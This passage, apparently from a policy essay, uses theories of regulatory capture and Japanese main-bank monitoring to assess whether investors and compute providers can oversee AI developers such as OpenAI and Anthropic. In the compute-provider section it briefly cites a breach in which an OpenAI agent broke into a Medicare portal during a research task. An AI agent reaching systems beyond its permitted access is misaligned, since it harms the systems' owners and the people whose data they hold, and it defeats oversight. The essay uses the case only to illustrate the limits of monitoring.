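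The principal can also make the secret less valuable. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress does this by rewarding the monopoly less for cutting costs, so an efficient firm gains less by posing as an inefficient one. An inefficient firm then makes less effort and charges more. Nobody pays a bribe, but the industry works worse than it would if bribery were impossible.

Later models changed some of these results. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, showed that when a supervisor monitors an agent's effort, collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is hard evidence. A payment record or a computer log would presumably qualify. But much of what a banker knew about a client was an impression that nobody else could check, and an investor's knowledge of an AI developer may be similar. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion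 in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish agreeing to misreport a finding from paying the supervisor to stop looking. The second kind would be hard to prove, because a supervisor who has stopped looking has no evidence to leak later.

### Silence that nobody buys

Tirole's supervisor has nothing of its own to hide, but a bank that has lent too much to a bad client does. Suppose that reporting the truth costs the monitor L, perhaps because it must write down a loan or admit an earlier mistake. By the same reasoning, though this step is not in Tirole's model, the reward now has to satisfy

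R ≥ G / (1 + λ) + L

If L is ¥70 million in the earlier example, the reward must rise from ¥40 million to ¥110 million. Even a perfectly enforced ban on favours would lower it only to ¥70 million. Without a reward for honest reports, the monitor stays silent even when the client offers nothing. This is tacit mutual protection, in which each side keeps the other's secret because revealing it would hurt both.

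The parties can protect one another without liking each other. Laffont and Tirole extend their model to include environmentalists, who want the monopoly to produce less because it pollutes. When Congress lacks information about costs, the monopoly keeps its extra profit and also produces less, so both sides gain and their influence adds up instead of cancelling out.

Regulatory capture means that a regulator has come to favour an industry over the public. It may involve a bargain, but Laffont and Tirole list subtler inducements, including a later job in the industry, friendships, campaign money for politicians who influence the regulator, and a quiet life without public criticism. Showing capture requires evidence that such inducements changed the regulator's decisions. A regulator that is lenient because it fears a financial panic shares an interest with the banks but has not necessarily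 been captured.

### A ministry that let no bank fail

Commentators called the ministry's approach the "convoy" policy, because it protected every member of the financial industry, however weak. Milhaupt and West explain it with cartel theory. The ministry and the firms it regulated jointly controlled which firms could enter each market, what they could sell and at what price. Any member of a cartel can gain by secretly offering customers a better deal, and the weakest member often has the least to lose. The group therefore has a reason to keep that member content.

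Milhaupt and West identify four unwritten rules that followed from this:

1. The ministry set terms that let the weakest firm survive.
2. No firm was allowed to fail.
3. If a firm got into trouble, its parent or main source of funds had to help it and let other creditors be repaid first.
4. The government stood behind the strong firms that had to help the weak ones.

Rule 3, which resembles the loss-sharing convention that Sheard describes among main banks, gave strong firms an incentive to watch weak ones. Rule 4 removed much of that incentive. Suppose that monitoring a borrower costs a bank ¥1 billion and cuts the chance of a ¥50 billion loss from 10 to 5 per cent. Monitoring then prevents ¥2.5 billion of losses on average, so a bank that bears the whole loss will monitor. If the bank expects the government to cover 80 per cent of any loss, its own average saving falls to ¥0.5 billion,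 which is less than the cost of monitoring, so it won't monitor.

In Diamond's theory, the threat that depositors will close the bank keeps the banker honest. Japan's deposit guarantee had also removed that threat. This left the ministry as almost the only party that could punish a careless bank, and letting a bank fail would have broken the ministry's own rule against bank failures.

The courts offered little help. Milhaupt and West note that people who sue usually deal with the system only once, so they have no reason to respect its unwritten rules, and that courts played almost no part in Japanese finance until the 1990s. Milhaupt (1996), in *A Relational Theory of Japanese Corporate Governance*, argues that law did a great deal to create long-term business relationships in Japan, through limits on the capital markets and court rulings on good faith, among other things. A national taste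 for harmony therefore doesn't fully explain these relationships, and other countries could produce similar ones with similar rules.

The convoy policy is better evidence of shared interest than of collusion. It was no secret, and it brought stability during decades of fast growth. But it made the ministry responsible for the survival of the firms it was supposed to discipline.

### The housing-loan companies

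The jusen were companies that banks and other financial firms founded in the early 1970s to lend to home buyers. They show how badly monitoring could fail when the monitors had other uses for the companies they were watching.

The founders were well placed to watch the jusen, since they held most of the shares and supplied almost 90 per cent of the directors. But they also competed with the jusen. As large companies turned to the bond market, banks moved into home loans, and the jusen's share of that market fell from just over 7 per cent in 1980 to less than 2 per cent in 1993. The jusen lent to companies instead, many of them property developers and speculators whom the banks considered too risky. Their lending to individuals fell from ¥317 billion in 1980 to ¥265 billion in 1990, while their lending to companies rose from ¥15 billion to ¥973 billion.

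The founders supplied many of these borrowers. A bank could send a customer who did not meet its standards to its jusen, often for a large fee, and at some jusen more than half of the lending came from such introductions. Milhaupt and West report a widespread understanding in Japanese finance that founders made their jusen take over the founders' bad loans and used the jusen to get around limits on their own lending. A bank that used its jusen in these ways had good reason not to look closely at the jusen's accounts, because they would have included loans to customers the bank had rejected.

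The ministry did not look closely either. The jusen took no deposits, so they fell outside ordinary bank supervision, and an official advisory panel saw little need in 1973 to regulate them. The ministry had legal power to "investigate" them but apparently did not use it until 1991. Meanwhile its retired officials had taken many of the top jobs:

| Position at the jusen, up to 1995 | Total | Former ministry officials |
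|---|---|---|
| Presidents | 26 | 10 |
| Chairpersons | 11 | 7 |

Serving officials were reluctant to criticise their former superiors, according to Milhaupt and West.

Much of the jusen's money came from farm cooperatives, which had more deposits than farmers wanted to borrow, partly because farmers near the cities were selling land to developers. In March 1990 the ministry tried to cool the property market by telling banks to expand their property lending no faster than their other lending. The cooperatives' loans to the jusen rose that year from ¥2.9 trillion to ¥4.9 trillion. Milhaupt and West trace the jump directly to the ministry's instruction, which was meant to restrain the banks but sent the cooperatives' money to the worst borrowers.

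As much as ¥13 trillion of the jusen's loans proved unrecoverable. From late 1995 to the summer of 1996, banks, cooperatives, ministries and politicians fought over who should bear the losses. The cooperatives had members in every electoral district and powerful friends in the governing party, so the negotiation was as much political as financial. Taxpayers eventually had to cover part of the losses.

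If the founders did use the jusen to hide bad loans, that was collusion by the definition above, because a monitor and its client concealed facts from the cooperatives and others who relied on the jusen's accounts. The ministry's inaction looks more like capture, since its former staff benefited from the arrangement. Both could have happened without a secret agreement between the banks and the ministry.

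### Failures, public money and reassurance

The jusen crisis was the first of several financial crises, and the banks' other bad loans were far larger. Milhaupt and West put the total at perhaps ¥80 trillion at its peak. Caballero and colleagues document that officials nevertheless kept predicting an early end to the problem.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | The Ministry of Finance insists that the banks will need no public money |
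| November 1997 | Hokkaido Takushoku Bank and Yamaichi Securities fail |
| 1998 | The government puts public money into the banks, and temporarily nationalises the Long-Term Credit Bank and Nippon Credit Bank |
| February 1999 | Vice-minister Eisuke Sakakibara says the problems will be over "within a matter of weeks" |
| 1999 | The government puts in more public money |
| 2002 | The Financial Services Agency, the new bank supervisor, says the banks have enough capital and need no more public money |

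Some of these statements may have been sincere, and a supervisor who announces that banks are insolvent can start a run on them. But each assurance also made it harder for officials to admit the truth later, which increased L in the reporting condition. An official who admitted in 1999 that a large bank was insolvent would have had to explain the assurances of 1997. A regulator that had publicly vouched for an AI developer's safety would face the same difficulty if it later found a serious fault.

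Public money did not necessarily end the forbearance. Caballero and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* claim that the government allowed banks to pass on almost half of the public funds from 1998 and 1999 to troubled construction companies by forgiving their debts. The government also urged banks to lend more to small and medium-sized firms, particularly after 1998. When it sold the Long-Term Credit Bank to private owners, it made them promise to keep lending to such firms, and it pressured them when they tightened lending standards.

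Those owners were outsiders who had no old loans of their own to hide. The government pushed the bank to lend more than it wanted to, which would hardly have been necessary if the banks had simply captured the government. The government seems to have had its own reasons for forbearance here, such as saving jobs and keeping voters' employers from going bankrupt.

### Retired officials at the banks

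Japanese officials often moved to well-paid jobs in the industries they had regulated, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Small firms hired them more often than large ones, which already had good contacts at the ministry. Main banks had a similar arrangement with their clients, whose boards provided posts for retiring bankers.

Horiuchi and Shimizu (1998), in *Did Amakudari Undermine the Effectiveness of Regulator Monitoring in Japan?*, explain banks' hiring of retired officials as a repeated game, in which the same parties deal with each other many times. In their model, the authorities use their monitoring to secure jobs for retiring officials, and supervise less strictly as a result. Such an arrangement could last without a contract. Suppose, with invented figures, that lenient supervision is worth 10 a year to a bank and a retired official's post costs it 4. A bank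 that stopped offering the post would save 4 this year, but if the ministry then became strict, the bank would lose a net 6 in every later year. The ministry would lose the posts if it became strict first, so both sides continue the arrangement.

Horiuchi and Shimizu's statistical analysis supported the model, and they conclude that the practice made bank management less prudent. Their analysis is the most direct evidence of capture in Japan, although a link between retired officials and weak supervision cannot show what anyone intended.

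The appointments may have been meant to help fix troubled banks, but the evidence for this is weak. Van Rixtel and Hassink (2002), in *Monitoring the Monitors*, consider three explanations: the jobs rewarded officials for their service, let the authorities oversee troubled banks, or let banks buy influence. An earlier discussion paper with the same title found that officials from the ministry and the central bank tended to join banks with poor profits. This fits the oversight explanation, but it fits bought influence nearly as well, because weak banks have the most to gain from a lenient supervisor. A better test is whether the banks became safer after the officials arrived, and Horiuchi and Shimizu's results suggest they did not.

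Unlike bribery, hiring a former regulator can be done openly. DeChiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that when a firm hires a lenient official, later officials see that leniency can lead to a job. A bribe has to stay secret, so later officials can't learn from it. The firm can also defend the appointment by pointing to the official's skills, which may be real. The same problem arises outside Japan. Laffont and Tirole quote a former American defence official's warning that an officer who was too strict with contractors might damage his chances of a second career with them.

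AI oversight seems especially vulnerable to this, because few people understand frontier systems well and many of them will at some point work for a developer. A regulator, auditor or investor that refused to hire from the industry, or to let its staff move there, would struggle to find enough experts.

### Capital that went round in a circle

Outside investors would have wanted to know what a bank's loans were worth before giving it more capital. Caballero and colleagues report that banks short of capital raised almost all of it from the government or from related firms, notably life insurers that depended on the banks for financing. Economists call this mutual financing double-gearing, because the same money supports two companies at once.

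The hypothetical bank's honest accounts left it with capital of 355 against risk-weighted assets of 5,000, short of the 8 per cent minimum. Suppose the bank now lends 50 to an insurer, which spends it on new shares in the bank. The bank reports capital of 405 and assets of 5,050, a ratio of 8.02 per cent, and complies with the rule, although no outsider has put in any money. If the bank fails, its shares are worthless, and the insurer may be unable to repay the loan.

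The insurer now has two reasons not to question the bank's accounts, because after a write-down its shares in the bank would be worth less and it might lose its own financing. The bank has a similar reason to overlook weaknesses at the insurer. The holdings are evidence of a shared interest, but they cannot by themselves show collusion, which would require an agreement to mislead policyholders or supervisors.

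They also undermine the idea that having its own money at stake makes a monitor trustworthy. A supervisor looking only at the bank's capital ratio would have seen a comfortable cushion against losses, but part of that cushion was the bank's own money coming back to it.

### The case for delay

Officials had a reasonable argument for waiting. If the hypothetical bank could not raise new capital, a single bad loan would force it to cut lending, and much of the cut would fall on sound firms because those are the firms able to repay. If every large bank did this in the same year, many sound firms would fail and more loans would go bad. Caballero and colleagues accept that the fall in share and land prices would have caused tremendous problems for any banking system.

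Delay could also have saved the banks money if land prices had recovered, because a bank that seized land at the bottom of a short slump would have taken a needless loss. Nobody in 1992 could be sure that prices would keep falling for ten years. By keeping weak firms open, the banks also kept people in work. Caballero and colleagues describe the government's growing liability for bank deposits as, in effect, a very inefficient programme for sustaining employment.

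The government had another way to prevent a credit collapse, which weakens the argument. Early public money, given on condition that the losses were counted honestly, would have protected sound borrowers without keeping hopeless ones in business. Voters would probably have resented it, especially after the jusen bailout, and officials could hardly ask parliament for money to cover a shortfall that they said did not exist.

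Waiting for land prices to recover was much easier to defend in 1992 than in 2002. By 2002, zombie firms had been holding back their competitors for years, and land prices had not recovered after a decade.

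## Investors as overseers of AI developers

A Japanese main bank lent to its client, owned some of its shares and ran its payment accounts. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have a similar mix of roles at OpenAI and Anthropic. They own large stakes in one or both developers, rent them data centres and resell their models. They also build their own AI models, so each competes with the company it would have to oversee.

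### Who owns what

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that the share sale raised about $93.5 billion. Seven suppliers of chips and computing power, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO but had not decided when to go ahead, according to O'Brien (2026).

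The table shows what each investor owns and what the developer has promised to buy from it. Most of the Anthropic figures come from the company's prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The terms of Microsoft's investment in Anthropic come from *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI announced the cloud contract that came with it.

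| Investor and developer | Stake | Value | Cloud services the developer has promised to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27 per cent | $135 billion (October 2025) | $250 billion, on top of earlier contracts |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6 per cent, no votes | $161 billion (flotation price) | At least $110 billion by 2036 |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4 per cent, no votes | $147 billion (flotation price) | At least $121 billion by 2033 |
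| Microsoft in Anthropic | $5 billion invested in 2025, more at the flotation | Not published | $30 billion |

These values change quickly. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by June 2026, which would make Microsoft's 27 per cent worth about $230 billion. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into more Anthropic shares, raising its stake to 23.6 per cent.

### Money that comes back

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, described these deals in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. They drew on internal documents that the FTC had compelled the five companies to provide. The staff use the term "circular spending" for an investment that the developer must spend largely on the investor's cloud services. Amazon had by then invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $4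 billion with Amazon. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google.

The documents suggest that several of the companies linked the investment to the cloud contract, although one cloud company said publicly that separate teams handled the two. One company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. The promised purchases have since grown much larger than the investments. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $33 billion, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $121 billion with Google.

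This resembles the double-gearing between Japanese banks and insurers in that the investor's sales depend partly on its own willingness to keep financing the customer. The important difference is that the insurer's money bought only the bank's shares, whereas Anthropic gets computing power it can use to earn money from its own customers.

Circular spending also reduces what the investor would lose if the developer failed. FTC staff quote an internal document in which one cloud company said it could resell the data-centre capacity or use it internally if its partner defaulted. Such a supplier has less at stake in the developer's survival than the size of the contract suggests.

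### Rights to know and rights to decide

Brundage and colleagues say investors are among the outsiders who cannot see inside an AI developer. That is probably true of most shareholders, but the FTC staff found that the big cloud companies could see a great deal. At least one received weekly revenue figures. In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. The documents also describe direct access to new models' specifications and to the methods for developing, testing and deploying them.

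The investors had weaker rights to influence decisions. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. The published report mentions no right to hear about safety incidents or to stop a release, although it omits many confidential terms.

Competition law discourages investors from seeking stronger rights. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board but gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. OpenAI offered its main investors regular meetings instead, partly to discuss safety and security.

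Anthropic gives its large corporate investors even less formal power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Amazon and Google can freely sell their shares but cannot vote them, because the shares gain a vote only when sold to an unrelated buyer.

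### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019, and it once had something close to a safety monitor's role. The two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for serious risks before release. In 2024 the New York Times reported a former OpenAI researcher's account that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using an OpenAI model in the test, then confirmed that it had.

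In this case the investor itself needed oversight. Microsoft wanted the model for its search engine, and a review could have delayed the product. A main bank that lent carelessly at least risked its own money on the client's judgement, whereas Microsoft was using the client's technology in its own business. One case involving a small test doesn't show that the board was useless, but it does show that a joint review can fail when both reviewers want to launch the product.

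A much larger test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board answered to a nonprofit mission and not to investors. Microsoft had no seat on it and learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and Microsoft then got its observer seat.

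Nadella's bargaining position was strong because Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology. The FTC staff quote his remark that week: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." Microsoft could credibly threaten to carry on without OpenAI, which gave it more leverage than most main banks had.

Microsoft used that leverage to protect its investment, though it also had customers to protect. The directors never publicly identified a specific danger from OpenAI's systems, so Microsoft did not knowingly overrule a safety warning. But the board had a duty to put the mission first, and Microsoft, the largest investor, helped to reverse the board's decision to fire Altman without waiting to learn whether its complaint was justified. Japanese executives were more likely to lose their jobs after poor earnings, but OpenAI was growing fast, and a financier who judged Altman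 by that growth would have wanted to keep him.

The October 2025 restructuring dealt mainly with money and technology. Microsoft got a 27 per cent stake and kept its access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. The agreement also created an outside panel of experts to verify any claim that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. The panel's finding would have determined when OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, so this provision also concerned money, though it looks like a safety check.

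Even this financial reason for an outside check soon weakened. The companies changed their agreement again in April 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue until 2030, whatever its technical progress. Microsoft could now work out what it was owed without knowing whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

The new agreement also ended a dispute over OpenAI's $50 billion deal with Amazon. The Financial Times had reported that Microsoft considered legal action to enforce its exclusive rights, according to *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50B Amazon deal*. Microsoft was evidently prepared to confront OpenAI over its own contract, but no comparable public confrontation over safety is known.

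| Episode | What Microsoft seems to have been protecting |
|---|---|
| Joint safety board | Safety, at least in design |
| Test in India, 2022 | Its own product |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Its investment and its customers |
| Restructuring, 2025 | Its stake, revenue and access to technology |
| Amazon dispute, 2026 | Its exclusive rights |

Microsoft may have raised safety concerns in private, and a successful private warning would leave little trace. But outsiders cannot credit Microsoft for warnings they never hear about, which is again the problem of the fifth premise.

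OpenAI's move to other clouds also recalls the large Japanese firms that left their main banks for the bond market. Microsoft lost exclusive rights and has less control over OpenAI than it had in 2023, but a lot of its money still depends on OpenAI doing well. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026).

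### Paying for one stage at a time

Venture capitalists have a better method of control than most shareholders. They give a start-up part of the money it needs, then look at the results before deciding whether to give it more. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 40 per cent chance of being worth $240 million, and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is $96 million, so funding it all at once would lose $4 million on average. But if the first $20 million is enough to show whether the project will work, the investor can spend the other $80 million only if it will. The expected profit is then 0.4 × (240 − 80) − 20 = $44 million.

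Aoki and Dinc describe the venture capitalist's powers. If the project fails, the venture capitalist's shares usually entitle it to be paid before ordinary shareholders. It can also dismiss the founder through the board, and the founder then forfeits any shares not yet earned. While the project goes well, control tends to move towards the founder.

Investors could in principle use each funding round as a safety review, refusing to fund the next stage until the developer had fixed a known problem. That would be much easier than creating a new right to halt the company. But investors use the rounds to find out whether a product works and sells. A model that does both can still be dangerous, and its success makes it easier for the developer to raise money elsewhere if an investor refuses.

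An investor's threat to withhold money is weak when the developer already has plenty, as Anthropic did in 2026. It raised $65 billion in May. When it filed its prospectus in October, it had about $131 billion on hand, according to the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The flotation and the sale to suppliers then brought in almost $118 billion more, before fees. No single investor could have stopped Anthropic's work that autumn by refusing to fund it. That could change, because Anthropic will need either fast-growing revenue or new capital to meet its commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion.

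An investor may also fund the next round to postpone writing down its existing stake, which would be the shareholder's version of evergreening. Suppose it owns 20 per cent of a private company last valued at $100 billion, and then learns that the company is really worth $80 billion. If outsiders price the next round at $80 billion, the investor's stake falls from $20 billion to $16 billion. If the investor instead buys another $1 billion of shares at the old price, it overpays by about $0.2 billion but postpones the $4 billion write-down. Auditors might object, and there is no evidence that anyone has done this at OpenAI or Anthropic.

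### What a halt would cost the investor

The stopping condition compares what a monitor expects to lose if its client continues with what it would lose from a halt. Take Microsoft's stake at its published value of $135 billion, and suppose that halting a training run would take 5 per cent off OpenAI's value. The halt would cost Microsoft $6.75 billion. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much an accident would damage OpenAI itself:

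| Share of OpenAI's value an accident would destroy | Microsoft's loss | Chance of an accident above which a halt pays |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $135 billion | 5 per cent |
| Half | $67.5 billion | 10 per cent |
| A tenth | $13.5 billion | 50 per cent |
| A twentieth | $6.75 billion | Never |

The 5 per cent figure is invented, but any other would give the same pattern. A breach like the one at Medicare would probably fall below the bottom row. As before, the size of the stake cancels out, so the later valuation of $230 billion would not change the percentages.

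The calculation depends on cloud sales too. If the halt also cost Microsoft $2 billion in profit on computing power, the threshold in the first row would rise from 5 to about 6.5 per cent. A disaster would reduce Microsoft's future sales as well, which would lower the threshold again unless it could rent the same data centres to other customers. An unexpected advantage of Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google is that Anthropic must pay the minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage", so a pause would not immediately reduce what the two companies are due, provided Anthropic could still pay.

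The damage to the investor's accounts could be more visible. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, of which $12.3 billion came from revaluing the stake after a funding round. Amazon reported these gains to its shareholders, and it would have to report the loss if the price fell. A 5 per cent fall from the flotation price would cost Amazon about $8 billion, and an 11 per cent fall would cost it as much as it has invested in Anthropic in total.

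Microsoft's accounts might show a smaller loss, because the $135 billion valuation comes from a deal and may differ from the stake's book value, but its shareholders would still notice. Unlike a Japanese bank, these investors would not break a capital rule by admitting a loss. They also earn enough elsewhere to absorb one, so the write-down should distort their decisions less than it did the banks'.

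### The case for investors

The strategic investors have several qualities that would be hard to find in another overseer. Their staff build frontier models and can understand what a developer shows them. Their contracts run into the 2030s, so they should care about damage that appears only after several years. They also sell software and cloud services to governments, hospitals and banks, and could lose some of that business if a developer they backed caused a disaster.

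An investor with stakes in several developers might also be more willing to halt one of them. Suppose a pause costs one developer $10 billion in value, $6 billion of which moves to a rival as customers switch. An investor that owns 10 per cent of the first developer alone loses $1 billion, while one that owns 10 per cent of both loses only $0.4 billion. Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but its holding in OpenAI is so much larger that the effect would be small. Google would gain directly if Anthropic's customers moved to its own Gemini models.

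But the same fact would make a halt by Google hard to trust. Anthropic would suspect Google of using the halt as a pretext to slow down a competitor. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that the cloud companies may learn things about its operations that help their competing products. That risk, like the risk of hold-up, gives it a reason to show them as little as its contracts allow. About 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces.

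The argument from reputation is stronger for a public disaster than for a near miss. An investor protecting its reputation has reason to prevent a disaster that would become public, but also to keep quiet about one that almost happened.

### What a flotation changes

Aoki and Dinc note that a venture capitalist's financing normally ends when the company goes public, though the investor often stays on the board. They also cite research suggesting that an investor who knows a project is doing badly may try to bring in new money from people who know less. Going public is the largest opportunity to do that. The law limits it by requiring the company to publish its risks, and most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's conflicts of interest comes from its prospectus.

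A public share price also makes it harder to postpone a write-down by funding a private round at the old price, because thousands of outside investors set the price every day. But the price also falls on bad news about profits, which includes a halt. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first trade in Anthropic's shares was at $111.50, against a flotation price of $83. That added about $55 billion to the value of Amazon's stake in a morning. A pause could wipe out similar sums just as fast. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as telling investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. Shareholders who believe this would punish a pause in that work more than almost any other.

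Dispersed ownership brings back the problem that Diamond's bank solved. Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the shares in its flotation for ordinary savers (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). These small shareholders have little reason to investigate the company, and they could not change its policy while the founders and the trust control the votes.

Large index funds, which buy a small piece of every listed company, are a partial exception. A fund that owned 1 per cent of the stock market would lose $5 billion if an accident cost other listed companies $500 billion, so it would count some of the harm that Microsoft or Amazon could ignore. It would not count harm to people who own no shares, and it would have to share the benefit of its monitoring with every other investor. Index funds also keep their costs low, which leaves little money for AI experts.

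Listing a developer's shares gives even a well-informed investor a reason to seek less information about the developer. Securities law generally forbids investors to trade on important information they received in confidence. An investor that learned of a dangerous fault would have to hold its shares until the news became public, so it might prefer not to ask if it wanted to remain free to sell. Amazon and Google could not have sold their Anthropic shares so easily before the flotation. Their exposure tied them to the company roughly as a large loan tied a main bank to its client, and the flotation has started to loosen that tie.

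## Compute providers as overseers of AI developers

An AI developer with more than $100 billion in hand can ignore any one investor, but it still needs computing power. The companies that run large data centres can refuse to supply that computing power, and they measure how much each customer uses. Some also own shares in their customers, which gives them an investor's mixed motives. But as suppliers, they have information and influence that most investors lack.

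### From checking customers to enforcing rules

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government adapt banking's know-your-customer rules for compute providers. These rules require a bank to find out who its clients are, who ultimately owns them and whether their transactions look suspicious. Compute providers would have similar duties for any customer whose use passed a threshold, set high enough to cover only the developers of the most capable models.

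The provider would record the customer's directors and owners, ask what the computing power was for, and tell the government about customers that fitted a high-risk profile. Warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold would give the provider time to complete the checks. The government could order the provider to pause or end its service to a customer that broke the rules.

Such checks work best against customers who hide their identity. Providers already know who OpenAI and Anthropic are, so the scheme would add little oversight of them unless providers also learned what those companies were doing.

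*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) went further and proposed four roles in which providers would support a regulator rather than replace it.

| Role | What the provider would do | How feasible it was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft | Good enough against opportunists, but not against well-resourced attackers |
| Record keeper | Keep data on who used how much computing power | Already common |
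| Verifier | Check customers' identities, the type of work and the amount of computing power | Probably feasible for very large jobs |
| Enforcer | Limit or cut off a customer's supply | Feasible for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

The securer's job is the easiest to give to a compute provider, because the developer also wants to protect its models. The other three jobs could put the provider in conflict with the developer, its customer.

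### What the meters show

Providers know how many chips a customer rents, of what type and for how long, because they need this to send the bill. From these figures they can estimate the number of calculations, or operations, that the customer has carried out:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed actually used × time

Suppose a customer rents 40,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and each chip can carry out 10¹⁵ operations a second. The customer could carry out at most about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Chips rarely run at full speed, and at 34 per cent of full speed the total would be about 1.06 × 10²⁶, just over the 10²⁶ at which a 2023 American executive order required reports.

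A customer's total compute use does not show whether they trained one large model, trained several small ones, or ran a finished model for millions of users. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to have a recognisable pattern, with tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate and exchanging little data with the outside world. The six providers they interviewed said that companies often already collect this kind of technical data to improve their service.

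Heim and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which software distinguished between ten AI model designs with 95 per cent accuracy, but they warn that real data centres are less tidy and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which are training runs it should report. Software that is right 95 per cent of the time would catch nine or ten of them, but it would also flag about 50 other jobs, so only about one warning in six would be correct. The provider could ask the customer about each warning, which is manageable when it has few customers this large.

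A compute provider normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data, so it cannot tell what data went into a model, which safety tests the developer ran or how the model behaved. Many customers choose a provider partly for this privacy. *Confidential computing*, which uses a protected area of a chip, might eventually let a developer prove one fact about a job, such as the result of a test, without revealing anything else. But the developer would have to cooperate, and someone would have to know which test to ask for.

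The Medicare breach shows how much a compute provider could miss. The OpenAI agent that broke into the portal was a finished model working on a research task, and it would probably have looked like any other model in use on a provider's meters.

### Chip-hours and payment accounts

A main bank also learned about its client from a service that the client needed every day. The comparison holds for some kinds of information and fails for others:

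| What the overseer wants to know | Main bank, from payment accounts | Compute provider, from its own records |
|---|---|---|
| Who the client is | Yes | Yes |
| How much it is doing | Yes, in money | Yes, in chip-hours |
| What kind of activity it is | Partly, from who pays whom | Partly, from patterns of use |
| Whether trouble is coming | Often, when customers stop paying | Rarely, since a dangerous model can use the same chips in the same way as a safe one |
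| Whether the underlying work is sound | No, so bankers relied on personal contacts | No, without access to code, data or staff |

The fourth row matters most. A bank wants to know whether its client will have the money to repay a loan, and it can judge this partly from the money coming into the client's payment account. A compute provider's records show the size of a training run. Larger runs tend to produce more capable models, so a large run is a reason to look more closely, but its size is little help in predicting whether a particular model will deceive its users or break into a government website.

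Some cloud companies know more about a developer than they could learn from metering its compute use, because their engineers work inside the developer. A provider without such a close partnership would not have this knowledge.

### From an executive order to export controls

American export law used to leave rented computing power largely unregulated. Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls American exports, decided in 2009 that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip could therefore rent one abroad.

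President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, came closer to what Egan and Heim wanted. It called for providers to report any foreign customer that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and for American developers to report their own large training runs. Heim and colleagues noted that the order set out no way to verify the developers' reports, and suggested using the providers' records. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the legal basis they had hoped to build on.

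The later rules mainly govern which countries and companies can use American chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but the agency announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for certain chip exports to China, including "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote use.

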